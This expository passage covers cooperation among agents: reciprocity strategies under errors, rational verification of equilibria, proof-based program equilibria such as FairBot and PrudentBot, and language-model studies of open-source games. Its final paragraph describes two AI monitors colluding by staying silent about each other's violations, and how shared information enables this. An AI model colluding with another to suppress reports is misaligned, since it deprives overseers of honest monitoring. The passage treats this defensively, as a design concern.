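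Partial reciprocity also avoids the endless alternation. Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, model actions as numbers, with higher numbers for more helpful actions. Each agent's next action is a weighted average of its own fixed kindness and the other's last action. If both agents give all the weight to the other's action, they play tit-for-tat and alternate for ever if their first actions differ. If at least one gives some weight to its own kindness, each agent's actions approach a fixed value. For example, two agents with kindness 0 and 0.5 who weight their own kindness and the other's action equally approach 1/6 and 1/3.

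Random mistakes make the difference between the two strategies larger. If each tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move with a small probability in every round, a mistake turns mutual cooperation into alternation. The next mistake turns alternation into mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, and a mistake during mutual defection brings alternation back. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of the time in each of the four combinations, and each player averages

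(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

instead of 3. Rarer mistakes only make the pair take longer to approach this average. How the game starts makes no difference either, as *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) notes for games with errors in general. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, two win-stay, lose-shift players still average about 2.95.

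But an opponent who always defects can exploit win-stay, lose-shift indefinitely. Against such an opponent, the strategy alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1. It averages 0.5 per round, while the defector averages 3. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, the defector averages 2.985, slightly more than the 2.95 that cooperation brings. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to a defector who makes no mistakes. An engineer who checked only the recovery formula would select win-stay, lose-shift and miss this weakness.

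The recovery result also depends on the players moving at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that neither strategy corrects mistakes when the players take turns. As with the eager robots' collision, the result of the check depends on the timing in the environment model.

### What holds if every agent pursues its own goal

So far, each controller has been fixed. Agents with different owners may change their behaviour when another strategy serves them better, so a useful property is one that still holds afterwards. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem by giving each agent a goal, usually a temporal-logic formula, and assuming that the agent prefers runs that satisfy it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing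 only its own. Rational verification checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every one. The tool EVE, presented in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check both.

Suppose both passage robots act at every step, and each has only the goal of getting across. If both use polite strategies, either robot could reach its goal by going in instead, so this is not an equilibrium. Two eager strategies are an equilibrium because the model lets the robots drive through each other and both arrive. The property "never inside together" is therefore false in at least one equilibrium.

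If both goals also include "never inside together", each robot can reach its goal whatever fixed strategy the other follows, by entering at the first step if the other waits and by waiting if the other enters. Both robots therefore cross safely in every equilibrium. However, A goes first in some equilibria and B in others, so if each robot acts on an equilibrium where it goes first, both enter and collide. The verified property therefore applies only to robots that have settled on the same equilibrium.

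An agent can also fail to achieve its goal in an equilibrium. Gutierrez and his co-authors show that, for one class of goals, this is possible only if the other agents can punish that agent for any attempt to deviate, by moving to states where they can keep it from ever achieving its goal.

Rational verification is much harder than ordinary model checking, as these results for finding an equilibrium with a given property show:

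| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any temporal-logic formula | Any temporal-logic formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Any temporal-logic formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Highest average payoff | Any temporal-logic formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

In the first row, the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already 2¹⁰²⁴ for n = 10. This lower bound holds without any unproved assumption. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory, though they may take a very long time. Ordinary model checking of temporal-logic formulas is also in PSPACE.

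GR(1) formulas state that if some things happen again and again, other things do too. This form suits reciprocity well. For example, "if B keeps giving way, A keeps giving way" is:

G F yieldsB → G F yieldsA

A robot can satisfy this formula if the other robot never gives way, so two such goals have the same weakness as the polite robots' promises.

These results assume that every agent can observe the whole state. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable with imperfect information. Two robots that cannot see each other's bookings have imperfect information, though small cases of the problem may still be solvable.

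### Programs that read each other's code

Tit-for-tat works only if the players expect to meet again. In a single round, a selfish player defects. But programs, unlike people, can read each other's code before they choose.

The simplest approach is to cooperate only with an exact copy. A program that does this, CliqueBot, cannot be exploited, but it defects against a program that differs from it only by an extra comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

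When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on the other finding a similar proof. Both searches succeed despite this circularity because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P", then PA proves P.

Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof has four steps:

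1. From the programs' code, PA proves □Q → P and □P → Q.
2. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q).
3. Together, these give □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P ∧ Q.

Each FairBot can therefore find the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P", and suppose S is provable. PA can then prove S. By checking that proof, PA can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove P. Since PA proves □P → P, P follows. This whole argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves that if S is provable, then P. This is S, so S is provable, and PA can conclude P.

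The polite robots each promise "if you cross, I will cross", and both promises are true if neither robot crosses. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and Löb's theorem rules out the case in which two FairBots both fail to find a proof. A program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect looks more generous, but two copies of it defect against each other, by the same proof with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

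FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and his co-authors regard this as a waste, since defecting would pay more, and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- In PA, that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- In PA+1, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and proving that a statement is unprovable in PA requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, cannot be exploited, and defects against unconditional cooperators. This makes it better than FairBot at serving its own interests, but anyone who values reciprocity for moral reasons would probably prefer FairBot, which repays cooperation even when it could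 defect without being punished.

### What proof-based cooperation needs

FairBot as described may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gave FairBot a limit of k characters per proof and showed that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none initially gave both the right answer and a valid reason.

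The result extends to pairs of different programs under these conditions:

- Each program cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate with it.
- Each program's limit is k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the other's code, so longer opponents get a longer search.
- G is an increasing function with G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ). The function f must grow more slowly than k, but faster than the length of a proof about proofs whose own length is proportional to log k.
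- The proof system can describe and check its own proofs without making them too much longer.
- The value of k for each program is above some threshold.

For an efficient proof system, f(k) = (log₂ k)² grows fast enough, so G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². Against a program of 1,000 characters, the limit would be more than 6 million characters above k. The theorem shows that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its value.

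Even when the length of a proof is limited, finding it by trying every text can take too long, because an alphabet of only two symbols gives 2¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters. A practical program would have to use a good prover instead, but a prover that misses some short proofs breaks the first condition. Each program must also read the code that its opponent will actually run, since an opponent that displays FairBot's code and runs something else can exploit a program that relies on the displayed code.

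Differences in language and style are less of a problem. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, provided that the systems share enough logic. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that instead looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. This program also cooperates with itself.

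*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept and describes an alternative that needs no proofs. The program simulates its opponent and bases its move on the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of acting without simulating. If that action is to cooperate and each program copies its simulated opponent's move, cooperation passes back up the chain of simulations. If the probability of acting without simulating is 5 per cent, a chain takes 20 steps on average.

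Researchers are also making the proofs more dependable. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete proof system for programs with limited searches and checked their results in Lean. When an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, they state this in the theorem.

### Tests with language models

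Language models can read code and judge it without a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better, but a program that relied on judgements with this error rate would sometimes cooperate with an exploiter, which FairBot never does.

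Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each side could see the other's previous program before writing its next one. At first, many programs analysed the opponent's code as they ran. Over ten rounds of rewriting, the programs became simpler, and most turned into variants of tit-for-tat, which respond only to the opponent's moves. The study used no formal verification, so nobody checked whether these programs recover from a mistake.

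*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces the code with plain English. One player either shares a sum of money with another or keeps it all, following a written strategy that may refer to the other player's. A language model reads both strategies and gives the decision. Among nine strategies, "Mirror", which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored highest.

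When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. Glass attributes the cooperative choice to the judge, not the strategy. A theorem guarantees that a FairBot cooperates with its copy, whereas a Mirror player's cooperation depends on the judge continuing to read the rule generously.

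In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in four games where players can cooperate or defect. All six defected throughout when they played only once and had no arrangement to support cooperation. Playing repeatedly with the same partner helped, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The most effective arrangements were contracts that attach payments to actions and mediators that choose moves for players who delegate to them. Both are enforceable, so players rely less on reading each other's intentions.

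Cooperation between agents is not always desirable. Suppose one language model monitors another, and each can report the other's violations. If both keep quiet, they are cooperating against the people who rely on the reports. Duclaux and colleagues study this case by limiting what each program learns about its opponent. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. A designer who wants honest monitoring may therefore need to hide from each agent much of what FairBot needs to see.
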